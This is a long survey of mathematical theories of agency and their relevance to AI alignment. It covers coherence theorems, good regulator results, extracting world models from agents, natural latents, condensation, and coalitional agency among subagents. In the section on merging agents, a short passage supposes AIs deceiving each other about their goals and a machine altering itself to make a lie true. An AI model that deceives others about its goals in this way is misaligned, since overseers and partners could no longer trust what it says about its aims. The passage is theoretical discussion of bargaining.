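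Getting from such results to a claim about a particular machine is much harder. An AI system whose beliefs violate the logical induction criterion need not suffer for it, because the criterion concerns unlimited profits made over infinite time from a reasoner that has to trade at its own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that the ideal will help designers build practical systems that are known to approximate it and so share some of its guarantees. That makes sense for systems designed this way, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that a system produced by training will approximate the ideal, or that it won't.

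Matolcsi admits that his bad policies look contrived and that it is hard to see why an agent would end up with one. He suggests that ruling them out would require theorems about which algorithms training is likely to select.

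## Theorems about what every successful agent must share

Another way to look for a theory of agency is to assume only that a system does well at some range of tasks, and try to prove what else must be true of it. Researchers call these results selection theorems, because evolution, markets and machine training all select for systems that do well. A feature that every successful agent must have doesn't depend on who or what built the agent, so a general theory can start from it. The main candidates are consistent preferences, a model of the world, and concepts that other agents share.

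### Coherent preferences

Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay ten cents to swap a drink for one it likes better. It starts with a cup of tea and $5. A trader offers it cocoa for the tea, then coffee for the cocoa, then tea for the coffee, for ten cents each. The agent now has its tea back and $4.70. After fifty swaps it has no money. This is called a money pump, and it works because the agent's preferences are circular.

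The money pump is an argument for one of the assumptions behind expected utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that the whole theory follows from four assumptions about an agent that chooses between lotteries, each of which is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C (transitivity). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it finds some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B (continuity). And if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30 per cent chance of A to a 30 per cent chance of B when the other 70 per cent is the same in both cases, and likewise for any other percentage (independence).

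They proved that an agent meeting these conditions chooses as if it had a utility for each outcome and maximised expected utility. The utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales. The proof also gives a way to measure them. For the delivery robot from the start of this report, an observer can set the utility of an early delivery at 10 and a missed one at 0. The observer then offers the robot either a certain on-time delivery or a gamble between early and missed, and varies the odds until the robot is indifferent. If that happens at a 70 per cent chance of early, an on-time delivery has a utility of 7.

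The theorem doesn't justify its assumptions, so they need separate arguments. The argument for independence also uses a money pump. Suppose the robot prefers the ring road to the bridge, but prefers the bridge when a coin toss will first decide whether the delivery goes ahead. Before the toss, it pays ten cents to change its booking from the ring road to the bridge. If the delivery goes ahead, it pays another ten cents to change back. If not, it has spent ten cents for nothing. An agent that foresees this can refuse the first change, or make it and stick to it, which is one reason some theorists reject independence.

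Completeness is harder to defend. An agent might have no view about whether A is better than B, which is different from finding them equally good. It might then swap A for B, later swap B for A minus ten cents, and end up worse off by its own standards. But it can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. So avoiding money pumps does not require complete preferences.

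A more basic objection is that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. If every history in which an agent acts in a particular way has a utility of 1, and every other history has a utility of 0, then an agent that acts that way maximises expected utility, even if it only twitches. The tea drinker maximises utility too, as long as tea it got in exchange for coffee counts as a different outcome from tea it had all along. It can then be described as valuing each swap more than the ten cents it pays. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its choices. One may be able to fit both to a purely random policy, even though acting at random takes no knowledge of the world.

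One reply is to restrict what the utility function may depend on. If only the final drinks and money count, the tea drinker is plainly making a mistake. The theorem then rules out a lot of behaviour, but only because someone has made an assumption about what the agent cares about. Another reply appeals to simplicity. The utility function made up for the twitching robot is as complicated as a full description of its twitches and predicts none of them in advance, whereas "this program tries to win at chess" is short and predicts a lot. A short utility function that predicts a system's behaviour in many new situations is a real discovery about the system, but no coherence theorem guarantees that one exists.

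The reply that best fits the idea of selection is that agents that waste resources should lose out to agents that don't, because money, energy and time are useful for nearly any goal. This is a good argument where rivals look for inconsistencies and exploit them. Elsewhere, consistency may use more resources than it saves. An agent with 1,000 options has 499,500 pairs to compare, and it gains nothing from correctly ranking pairs that never come up.

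The theorem also treats two descriptions of the same lottery as the same lottery, which is a problem for bounded agents because they face logical uncertainty. An agent that cannot calculate a distant digit of π may value a bet on it that is certain to win differently from the prize itself, without any flaw in its preferences. Richens and colleagues note that current AI agents do not satisfy the usual rationality assumptions, and they prove their own theorem without them. Coherence is still a reasonable standard for an agent to aim at, but we can infer little from it about what is inside a successful agent.

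### Regulators and the information they need

The search for a theorem about world models goes back to 1970, when the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that the 1970 paper has more than 1,700 citations and that people still debate whether it shows what its title claims.

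Conant and Ashby consider a system in some random state and a regulator that responds to it. The state and the response together determine an outcome, and regulation is successful when the outcome has the lowest possible entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero when the outcome is certain, 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 3 bits for a random choice among eight equally likely possibilities. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest successful regulator always gives the same response to the same state. They call this mapping from states to responses a model of the system.

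That is a very weak sense of "model". Suppose a greenhouse stays at 20 degrees in any weather as long as its vent is shut. The best regulator keeps the vent shut, so it maps every kind of weather to the same response, and under the theorem this counts as a model of the weather. Richens and colleagues make the same criticism. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* pointed out that "good" here only means that the regulator keeps the outcome regular, so a heater that burned the greenhouse down every day would be perfectly good. The theorem also covers only the simplest successful regulators, so it doesn't show whether more complicated ones contain a model.

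John Wentworth, who wrote *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thought the original paper might have the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper he had seen. In his version, the regulator must store information from its observations before it learns which of many goals it will have. If the possible goals are varied enough, the smallest memory that never worsens its performance has to hold the probability of each state of the system given the observations. This is much closer to what people usually mean by a model, because the regulator has to be ready for many goals.

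*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) repairs the theorem differently. Researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model inside. The paper proves that an observer can still interpret any system that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The model may be trivial, as with the greenhouse vent, and it belongs to the observer's description rather than to the system alone. This makes the theorem general, but much less useful for finding beliefs inside a machine. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) replaces entropy with the length of the shortest program that produces the outcome. Roughly, the more a regulator simplifies what the world does, the more likely it is that the regulator and the world share more than a little information.

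The Touchette-Lloyd theorem gives a number for how much information an agent needs. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, consider an environment in state *X*, an action *A*, and a resulting state *Y*. Let Δ*H* be the entropy of *X* minus the entropy of *Y*, which is how much uncertainty the agent has removed. They prove that

$$\Delta H \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(X;A)$$

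The last term is the mutual information between state and action, the number of bits that the action reveals about the state. The term before it is the most entropy that a blind agent, one whose action doesn't depend on the state, could remove from any starting distribution. An agent that removes more than this must be using at least one bit of information about its environment for each extra bit of entropy it removes.

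For example, a ball is equally likely to be behind any of eight doors, so its position has 3 bits of entropy. The agent names a door. If the ball is there, it rolls to door 1, and otherwise it stays where it is. A blind agent that always names door 8 reduces the entropy only to 2.75 bits. An agent that can see the ball always names the right door, so the ball always ends up behind door 1 and the entropy falls to zero. The baseline in the formula is 1 bit, because a blind agent could remove that much if the ball were equally likely to start behind door 1 or door 8. An observer who sees the entropy fall by 3 bits can therefore conclude that the agent's actions carry at least 2 bits of information about where the ball was, though they actually carry 3.

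The proof works one action at a time. In the cases where the agent named door 5, it behaves exactly like a blind agent that always names door 5, starting from the distribution of balls found in those cases. It therefore can't remove more than the blind maximum. The same holds for every other door, so the rest of the improvement must come from how the agent's choices sort the cases, which mutual information measures. The distribution can differ from door to door, so the baseline has to allow for any starting distribution.

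The bound can be very loose. If the room also had a button that sent the ball to door 1 from anywhere, a blind agent could remove all 3 bits by pressing it. The theorem would then imply nothing about an agent that ignored the button and found the ball by sight. A similar inequality, with a correction term, applies to agents that steer outcomes towards a chosen target distribution, which is closer to having a goal than reducing entropy is.

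The theorem holds for bounded agents, since it assumes nothing about how the agent computes. But information about the present state of the world is much less than a world model. Noise-cancelling headphones carry a great deal of information about incoming sound, but they can't predict what will happen if someone slams a door. Touchette and Lloyd left most of what makes an agent interesting for future work: memory, learning, adaptation and systems of many interacting parts.

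### Extracting a world model from behaviour

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that agents need to know how the world works, meaning what would happen if they acted differently, in order to cope with change. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains the result for an agent that keeps its regret low under many different interventions on its environment. An observer can ask the agent what it would do under various interventions and use the answers to reconstruct the causal structure of everything that affects its utility.

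For example, a farm robot that covers the crops when the barometer falls does well for years by relying only on the correlation between the barometer and rain. If someone jams the needle, the robot starts making mistakes unless it knows that air pressure both moves the needle and brings the rain. A robot that does well whatever anyone jams, moves or removes must know what causes what.

Richens and colleagues then asked what an agent needs to pursue new goals in an environment that stays the same. They had in mind an old dispute about whether intelligent behaviour requires an internal representation of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from acting and sensing alone. If Brooks was right, developers could train general agents without needing them to learn how the world works.

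The theorem assumes a finite environment whose rules don't change. The agent sees the full state and takes an action, and the environment then moves to each possible new state with some probability *p*, which depends on the old state and the action. Any state can be reached from any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "get to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The longest sequence the agent can handle is its goal depth, *n*. The agent need not be perfect. It has a failure rate δ, meaning that for every goal up to depth *n* its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only the agent's policy can calculate an estimate *q* of every transition probability *p*, with an error limited by

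$$|q-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

To get the estimate, the observer offers the agent a series of choices between two goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a hatch 70 per cent of the time. Both goals involve pulling the lever ten times, returning to it after each pull. The agent can aim for the hatch to open at most *r* times or more than *r* times. When *r* is 6, "more than six" succeeds with probability 0.65 and "at most six" with probability 0.35, so a perfect agent chooses "more than six". When *r* is 7, "at most seven" has a probability of 0.62, so the agent switches to that goal. From the switch, the observer concludes that the hatch opens somewhere between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time. More pulls give a narrower range. The agent never has to pull the lever, because the observer only needs to know which action it would choose.

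An imperfect agent may choose the less likely goal when the two are almost equally likely, but not when one is much more likely than the other. If it picked "more than seven" in this example, its chance of success would be 38 per cent lower than the best available. An agent with a failure rate below 38 per cent must therefore switch from one goal to the other at the same point as a perfect agent.

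For the lever, the error is at most about 0.07 for an agent with a goal depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, and at most 0.007 if the depth is 10,001. Even an agent that usually fails must encode an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences. But if the hatch opens only once in a thousand pulls, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, five times the true probability. So an agent can meet the theorem's conditions and know almost nothing about rare events, including disasters.

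At a depth of 1 the formula gives no bound, and Richens and colleagues prove that no method could derive one from the agent's policy alone. An agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action can be optimal while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. It needs to know only which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition and makes its bound useless. A simplified version of the algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell with goal depth at about the rate expected from the theorem. So the result seems to hold even when its assumptions are violated to some extent, at least in a small environment.

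This is the strongest of the selection theorems because it starts from competence, which people can measure, and allows for mistakes. Its main weakness is its choice of goals. A goal such as "make the hatch open more than seven times in ten" tests almost directly whether the agent knows how often the hatch opens, so an agent that handles every such goal well has in effect shown that it knows the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues answer that the proof needs only *n* simple goals for each estimate, rather than every goal up to that depth, and that other kinds of tasks would probably also work. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that the tasks people actually give to AI systems would work.

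The assumption that every state can be reached from every other rules out permanent mistakes, as it does in Kosoy's results on infra-Bayesian learning. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes two other restrictions by extending the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random. The number of transitions is a more practical problem. The small test environment already has 2,000 transition probabilities, and an environment described by a hundred yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states, too many for any agent to store a separate probability for each transition or for any observer to ask about them all. Richens and colleagues hope that better algorithms will let people extract models from capable agents and use those models to check plans for safety.

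Brooks's supporters can accept the theorem and keep much of their view. It shows that the agent's policy contains all the information in a world model but, as Richens and colleagues say, not that the agent consults a model or plans with it. A giant table listing what to do in every situation would also satisfy the theorem. This matters for a theory of agency because the theorem establishes what every general agent must know but leaves open how any of them is organised.

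### When beliefs and desires come apart

People usually explain an agent's behaviour by its beliefs and desires. The separation principle, a result from control theory, shows when an agent can have these as separate parts without performing worse.

Suppose a controller can't see the state of the system it controls and gets only noisy measurements. The aim is to find the best rule for choosing the next action based on past measurements and actions. Under broad conditions, one can always build an optimal controller from two parts. The first uses the history to calculate the probability of each possible state, even though the problem is defined without reference to beliefs. The second uses those probabilities to choose an action, and is the only part that depends on the goal. If the environment changes but the goal doesn't, the first part has to be revised.

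In the special case where the system is linear, the noise follows a bell curve and the cost function is quadratic, the controller can act as if its best estimate of the state were correct. In general, it needs the probability of each possible state. If the delivery robot thinks the bridge is 60 per cent likely to be open and acts on its best guess, it will take the bridge, although the ring road has the higher expected utility. The robot may also choose an action for what it will learn, such as a detour past a sign that shows whether the bridge is open. The principle still holds then, because the second part can plan for how the robot's beliefs will change.

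The principle gives a mathematical reason to treat beliefs and desires as more than a way of talking. But it shows only that an optimal agent can have separate beliefs and desires. A table of responses could produce the same behaviour without separate parts, and a trained network need not have them. The principle also takes the desires as given, in the form of an objective to optimise, so it explains why they can be separate from beliefs but not why an agent has them.

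The separation depends on having enough computing power to work out the probabilities. Suppose the robot has enough memory to track only one thing. If it delivers parcels, it should track the bridge, and if it photographs herons, it should track the river. Changing its goal now changes what it should have beliefs about, so its beliefs and goals are no longer independent. The separation can also break down when the agent's model of the world is wrong, or when other agents respond to what it does. People and machines usually face these conditions, so here a good theory of ideal agents may be a poor guide to bounded ones.

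### Natural latents

Two agents can predict the world equally well and still think about it in different terms. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to give a machine a goal. The diamond-making program needs something in its model that corresponds to carbon atoms, and its designers need to know that the correspondence will last when the model changes. The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine argued that theories with the same testable predictions can have radically different internal structures. Yet toddlers learn words from a few examples, which would be impossible if they had to search through every concept that fits.

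Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when translation between two agents' concepts is guaranteed. A latent variable is something an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Take two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂, so Λ accounts for everything that links them.
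- **Redundancy:** Λ can be worked out from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

Temperature is a good example. Two well-separated parts of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so a thermometer in either part is enough to find it. Given the temperature, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one part give practically no information about those in the other.

The bias of a coin is an approximate example. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Given the bias, the flips are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Either batch gives an estimate of the bias to within about three percentage points, so redundancy holds roughly. Redundancy would fail badly if each flip were treated as a separate part of the world, because a single flip gives very little information about the bias. Grouping also helps because the error bound Wentworth and Lorell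 prove grows with the number of parts. They therefore prefer to treat 1,000 rolls of an unfair die as two halves of 500.

They measure the error with a simpler variable, whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, someone who has seen only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this variable, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. Their theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the true bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same variable.

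The example also shows that satisfying one condition can make the other harder to satisfy. The exact bias, to twenty decimal places, explains everything the batches have in common, but nobody could recover it from either batch. "Heads-leaning or tails-leaning" is easy to recover but leaves much of the link between the batches unexplained, because a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time will do so in both. A rounded bias is a compromise between the two.

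Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to everything that could happen in *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each has a latent that satisfies mediation, but they may otherwise think in completely different ways. They prove that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof is short. Redundancy means that *X*₁ and *X*₂ each contain the value of Alice's latent. Bob's latent satisfies mediation, so it captures everything *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common and must therefore determine Alice's. For the converse, Bob can use the whole of *X*₁ as his latent, because *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂ once it is known. If Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, it must then be computable from *X*₁ alone. Bob could equally use *X*₂, so it must also be computable from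 *X*₂ alone. Together these requirements are the redundancy condition. The theorem holds approximately when its conditions do, and if both agents use natural latents, each can translate the other's.

Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that can be determined with certainty from either part alone and that accounts for everything linking the two parts. For example, two thermometers in the same room might each be wrong by up to five degrees. Their readings are linked because the room's temperature affects both, but neither reading determines that temperature, so it is not a natural latent of the two readings.

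The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is the hardest to apply to bounded agents. It only has to hold for two parts of the world, which makes it more realistic. But the most important case for alignment is a machine that predicts better than people do, and the assumption fails wherever the machine has that advantage. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into parts.

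Another gap is that Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's without anyone being able to calculate it. "A function of Bob's latent" only means that Bob's latent determines the answer. If Bob stored his concepts in a form as hard to read as an encrypted file, Alice's concept would still be a function of his, but she might never find the function. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would have to do the hard work of matching words to latents themselves.

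The theorem doesn't show that agents will use natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the link between the parts, so a system that can pass along only limited information should tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that appears in every part, which suits a system that must still work when one input is missing. These arguments are promising because they rely on agents being limited, while most theorems in this field assume the opposite. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems behave this way.

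### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, from 2025, covers whole systems of concepts. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, compares it with compression in his 2025 review, *Condensation*. A well-compressed file is as short as possible, but it is unreadable until someone unpacks all of it. Eisenstat instead asks how to organise information so that someone can answer any set of questions about it while looking up as little as possible.

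Demski pictures an information desk with a shelf of notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks some questions, the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching label, and the goal is to keep the total number of pages fetched as low as possible. Suppose visitors ask about buses and trains. Each answer takes 30 pages, 10 of which are a calendar of public holidays that both answers need. If everything is in a single 50-page notebook, the clerk has to fetch all 50 pages even for a question about buses. With two separate 30-page notebooks, the clerk fetches only 30 pages for one question but 60 for both. The best arrangement is a 10-page calendar with both labels, a 20-page notebook for buses and another for trains. The clerk then fetches 30 pages for one question and 50 for both, which are the lowest possible totals. "Public holidays" becomes a separate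 concept because both answers use it.

Eisenstat calls the arrangement a perfect condensation when the cost matches the theoretical minimum for every set of questions. He proves that any two people who condense the same information almost perfectly end up with notebooks that approximately correspond. *Elementary Condensation* (2026) takes this to mean, roughly, that there is a right answer to which concepts are in the data. Eisenstat is wary of this reading. According to Demski, he thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective and prefers to speak of what agents have in common. Demski adds, however, that the mathematics does give conditions under which one set of concepts is correct.

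If a set of observations has a natural latent, that latent can serve as the notebook that carries every label, and the result is a condensation. The agreement between two agents' natural latents then follows as a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. Condensation is more general because it also allows concepts that only some of the observations share, arranged in levels, and details that belong to one observation alone. However, the agreement it guarantees is weaker. The theorem guarantees a match only when each notebook is read together with the more general notebooks above it, and in imperfect cases some information may end up in neighbouring notebooks.

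Perfect condensation is often impossible. Suppose Ann and Ben each flip a fair coin, and a third person writes down whether the results match. Each of these three facts contains 1 bit, and any two are independent, so putting two in the same notebook would increase the number of bits the clerk needs to answer a single question. With three separate notebooks, the clerk needs 3 bits to answer a visitor who asks all three questions. But any two of the facts determine the third, so 2 bits should be enough. The same problem arises with the radio signal and power use that reveal a key only in combination.

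Demski also thinks condensation is not a very good model of thinking. It counts the effort of fetching information but ignores the effort of computing with it, and the rule that the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching label seems artificial. Dropping that rule makes the problem trivial, because every question could then have its own compressed answer. Demski suggests that counting storage as well might give a more realistic theory. Demski's follow-up, *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), emphasizes being able to answer typical questions from a small part of the information. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) surveys further ways to develop the theory.

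In the discussion of Demski's review, a reader asked why condensation should help people interpret AI systems. Part of the answer was that Eisenstat's theorem gives some evidence that different minds would organise the same problem in similar ways, because it proves that they do under some conditions. The reader asked how strong that evidence was and was pessimistic about this style of work, arguing that such theories start too general to prove much, then need questionable assumptions that change what their theorems mean, and finally leave out something essential, such as how much computation is needed. The complaint about computation applies to condensation and natural latents as they stand. It applies less to the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which covers any agent that is competent enough, however it computes. But that theorem concerns what the agent knows about the world, and people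 would need to understand the concepts the agent uses to represent that knowledge in order to give it a goal.

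## Theories meant to hold at every scale

Every theorem so far assumes a single agent with a settled boundary. In practice, an observer can often choose where to draw that boundary. A shipping company can be treated as an agent because it sets prices, sues rivals and plans years ahead. But it is also made up of departments that defend their own budgets, and the departments are made up of people, who may have conflicting desires, such as wanting a cigarette and wanting to quit smoking. A scale-free theory of agency would hold for an agent, its parts and the groups it belongs to.

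The idea that a mind is a society of smaller agents is old, and Marvin Minsky wrote a book about it in 1986. Richard Ngo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, took it up in March 2025. He sees so many similarities between subagents (parts of a mind with their own beliefs and goals), people, companies, countries and civilisations that he expects one theory to cover them all. This is only his impression, but there is also a practical reason to want such a theory. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond warn in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) that several simple AI systems might accidentally form a collective agent with goals that none of them has. Someone with only a theory of individual agents could not tell when this had happened.

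### What expected utility and active inference leave out

Ngo thinks expected utility theory works well for one-off choices among fixed options, as in game theory, but less well for agents that learn. The theory treats beliefs and goals as separate, but a real agent builds both from the same concepts, so changing a concept changes both. A child who wants to discover a continent and then learns that none are left has to revise a belief and an ambition together. Agents also pick up habits by trial and error. A new salesperson may find that small talk brings in orders long before understanding why, which is hard to describe as choosing the action with the highest expected utility. Theories of machine learning might fill these gaps, but Ngo finds them too broad to be informative.

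He is more hopeful about active inference, a neuroscience theory begun by Karl Friston and others. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit, an alignment researcher, calls it very ambitious because its supporters claim to have a general theory of agency in living systems. It builds on predictive coding, which models the brain as a stack of layers. Each layer predicts the activity of the one below, and the lowest predicts signals from the senses. What a person sees is a compromise between the predictions coming down and the signals coming up. This is why a picture of apparently random blots can suddenly look like a dog once someone says a dog is there.

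Active inference explains action in the same way. Let *o* be what the agent observes, *s* the hidden causes of it, *p* the agent's model of the world and *q* its current beliefs about the causes. The agent tries to keep a quantity called variational free energy low:

$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\,\big]-\log_2 p(o)$$

The first term measures how far the agent's beliefs are from those it would hold if it applied its model perfectly. The second is surprise, which is large when the observation had a low probability under the model. Perception reduces the first term by changing beliefs, and action reduces the second by changing what there is to observe. If a person's model assigns a 90 per cent chance to feeling warm and 10 per cent to feeling cold, feeling cold produces 3.3 bits of surprise and feeling warm only 0.15, so the person puts on a coat. The prediction of warmth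 works as a goal because the person acts to make it true instead of revising it.

Expected utility maximisation is a special case. The agent maximises expected utility if each outcome's utility is the logarithm of its probability in this model and the value of gathering information is ignored. With base-2 logarithms, an outcome to which the agent gives eight times the probability of another has a utility three units higher. One reader of Ngo's proposal pointed out that it also makes many biases and addictions count as goals, since they too are predictions that resist correction.

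Ngo objects that active inference doesn't explain how goals within one agent can scheme against each other. When a smoker is trying to quit, for example, the wish for a cigarette may win by putting off the decision until after a few drinks. Two active inference agents can play games against each other, but the parts inside each one cooperate, so Ngo concludes that the theory privileges one level over the rest. Supporters of active inference would dispute that conclusion. *Multiscale integration* describes an organism as a nested set of Markov blankets, which are boundaries whose states screen off what is inside from what is outside. The nesting runs from the structures inside a cell up to a whole species, and which boundary matters depends on what one is investigating. Active inference therefore does apply at many levels, but Ngo's complaint about scheming goals still holds, because a boundary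 around each part doesn't explain how the parts bargain or deceive one another.

### Merging two agents

His alternative is coalitional agency, the view that an agent is a coalition of competing and cooperating subagents, each of which is also a coalition. He approaches it from both existing theories. Starting from expected utility, he asks what a coalition of expected utility maximisers would look like.

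In 1955, John Harsanyi gave the standard answer to how a group's utility relates to its members' utilities. If the group and each of its members satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant. The indifference condition means that the group's expected utility cannot change while all the members' expected utilities stay fixed. Since expected utility is linear in the probabilities, the group's utility must have this form.

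Ngo tests this on two people dividing cakes. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten cakes, and each one's utility is the number they get. They merge into an agent that gives Alice's utility a weight of 0.6 and Bob's 0.4. If Alice gets *a* cakes, the total is 0.6*a* + 0.4(10 − *a*) = 4 + 0.2*a*. Each extra cake for Alice raises the total, so she gets all ten. If the weights are swapped, Bob gets all ten. If they are equal, every division scores 5 and the merged agent is indifferent between them, so the tiniest bribe could make it give all the cakes to one person. Ngo finds none of these outcomes satisfactory. He thinks the underlying problem is that nothing in the merged agent protects Alice's and Bob's separate interests.

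The all-or-nothing result comes from the linear utilities rather than from the weighted sum. If each person's utility is instead the square root of their number of cakes, a second cake is worth less to them than the first, and the merged agent maximises 0.6√*a* + 0.4√(10 − *a*). At the best division, slightly more cake for either person would add the same amount to the total, so 0.6/√*a* = 0.4/√(10 − *a*). Alice therefore gets 2.25 times as much as Bob, or about 6.9 cakes to his 3.1.

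Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this point in reply, and added that people with truly linear utilities wouldn't mind an all-or-nothing deal. Suppose the same ingredients make 12 cakes to one person's taste or 10 to the other's, and Alice and Bob are equally likely to be the one who could get 12. If they split the ingredients evenly, each can expect 5.5 cakes. An agent that weights them equally uses all the ingredients for whoever could get 12, so each can expect 6.

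The LessWrong user cousin_it made a more general argument. Two agents that merge should not settle for an arrangement if another would be better for both. The remaining arrangements form the Pareto frontier, and as long as lotteries are available, every point on it maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. With square-root utilities, the squares of the two utilities add up to ten, so the frontier is a quarter circle. Each division between the extremes then has its own ratio of weights, and an even split needs equal weights. With linear utilities, the frontier is a straight line, so no choice of weights singles out the even split, but Alice and Bob can toss a coin to decide which of them the merged agent will serve.

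Ngo accepted Greenblatt's points but replied that they hold only for idealised bargaining. In real bargaining, each side gains by lying. If Bob convinces Alice that he enjoys cake one and a half times as much as he does, and the agreed weights stay the same, the merged agent gives him 5 cakes instead of 3.1. Anyone who learns that they will get nothing, or who loses a coin toss, also has a strong reason to break the deal. And agents often have no way to build the ideal merger. In a marriage, it might be most efficient for one partner to make every decision while giving full weight to the other's wishes, but few people would trust a partner with that much power, so each keeps control of some decisions, even though the results will sometimes clash.

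One commenter suggested that machines could do better. Two AIs could jointly supervise building a successor for each of them, check that both successors run the agreed code, and hand over their resources to them. Ngo thinks this works only if the goals are written explicitly in the code, which they are not in a neural network. Even with readable goals, a machine might alter itself to match a useful lie, for example by making itself furious whenever it goes without cake. The other side replied that very capable AIs might guess each other's real goals from their histories, or develop ways to open their workings to each other. Ngo doubts that they could guess goals from histories, because an equally capable rival can put as much effort into deceiving as the other puts into detecting.

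Greenblatt and cousin_it are right that the cake example is not an argument against weighted sums. The example still shows that Harsanyi's theorem takes honesty and enforcement for granted. Economists have studied how to secure both for decades, as mechanism design, so this is more a second subject that a theory of coalitions would have to include than a flaw in expected utility.

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, responds more radically by rejecting the independence axiom. Suppose Alice and Bob have one cake that they can't cut, and it is equally good for either of them to have it. Independence then implies that tossing a coin for the cake is no better than giving it to either of them. Many people would say the toss is better because it is fair. Garrabrant argues that rational agents should be able to lock in values such as fairness through earlier agreements, or even hypothetical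 ones.

His approach to combining agents multiplies their utilities, whereas Harsanyi's adds them. With ten cakes, linear utilities and the original weights, it maximises *a*^0.6 × (10 − *a*)^0.4, which gives Alice six cakes and Bob four. It also ranks a fair toss for all ten above giving them all to either person, because the toss gives each an expected 5 cakes and a product of 5, while giving all ten to one person makes the product zero. But if Alice wins the toss, a group that considered only what could still happen would want to toss again, so it must treat the agreement as binding. A defender of independence can reply that "Alice gets the cakes after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Alice gets the cakes". This preserves the axiom, but distinguishing outcomes by how they came about would also let the tea drinker defend circular preferences.

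### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo proposes that subagents bargain over a procedure for making decisions instead of over outcomes, since nobody can list every future situation. He wants the procedure to be incentive-compatible, meaning that each party does best by following it honestly. For example, each subagent could take charge of one type of decision, or they could vote between two options.

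His best-known example, in which one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, does not quite qualify. An honest cutter is guaranteed half the cake, but one who knows the other person likes only chocolate can do better. If the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, the cutter can put 51 per cent of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. The chocolate lover takes the first piece, leaving the cutter about three-quarters of the cake.

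Another commenter thought the definition shouldn't be based on honesty. Game theorists can turn any procedure into an equivalent honest one by making each party's lies part of the procedure, so requiring honesty excludes very little. The commenter would instead call a group a single agent to the extent that it reaches efficient outcomes, with friction among its members making it less of one.

A voting rule or a division of duties may also have no beliefs or goals of its own. To recover them, Ngo starts again from active inference and asks what it would need to withstand conflict between subagents, which he defines here as roughly consistent clusters of beliefs and goals. When subagents make different predictions, the standard method averages the predictions and gives more weight to the more confident ones. If one subagent predicts 10 degrees and another predicts 20 with equal confidence,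 the average is 15. If the second claims four times the confidence of the first, the average is 18, so a subagent can pull the average toward its own prediction by exaggerating its confidence.

For predictions, Ngo would replace the average with a market like the one inside a logical inductor, where a subagent that exaggerates loses money.

He does not think a market would work as well for actions. A trader who expects a holiday can profit by predicting only the flight, but a subagent that wants the holiday needs the flight, the hotel and the time off together. So he would auction control of whole plans, following a framework that Abram Demski helped develop. The highest bidder carries out its plan and receives the reward. A subagent that expects a reward of 6 gains 1 if it pays 5 and loses 2 if it pays 8, so it should not bid more than 6. One reader objected that it might still bid too much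 to mislead the others and profit later.

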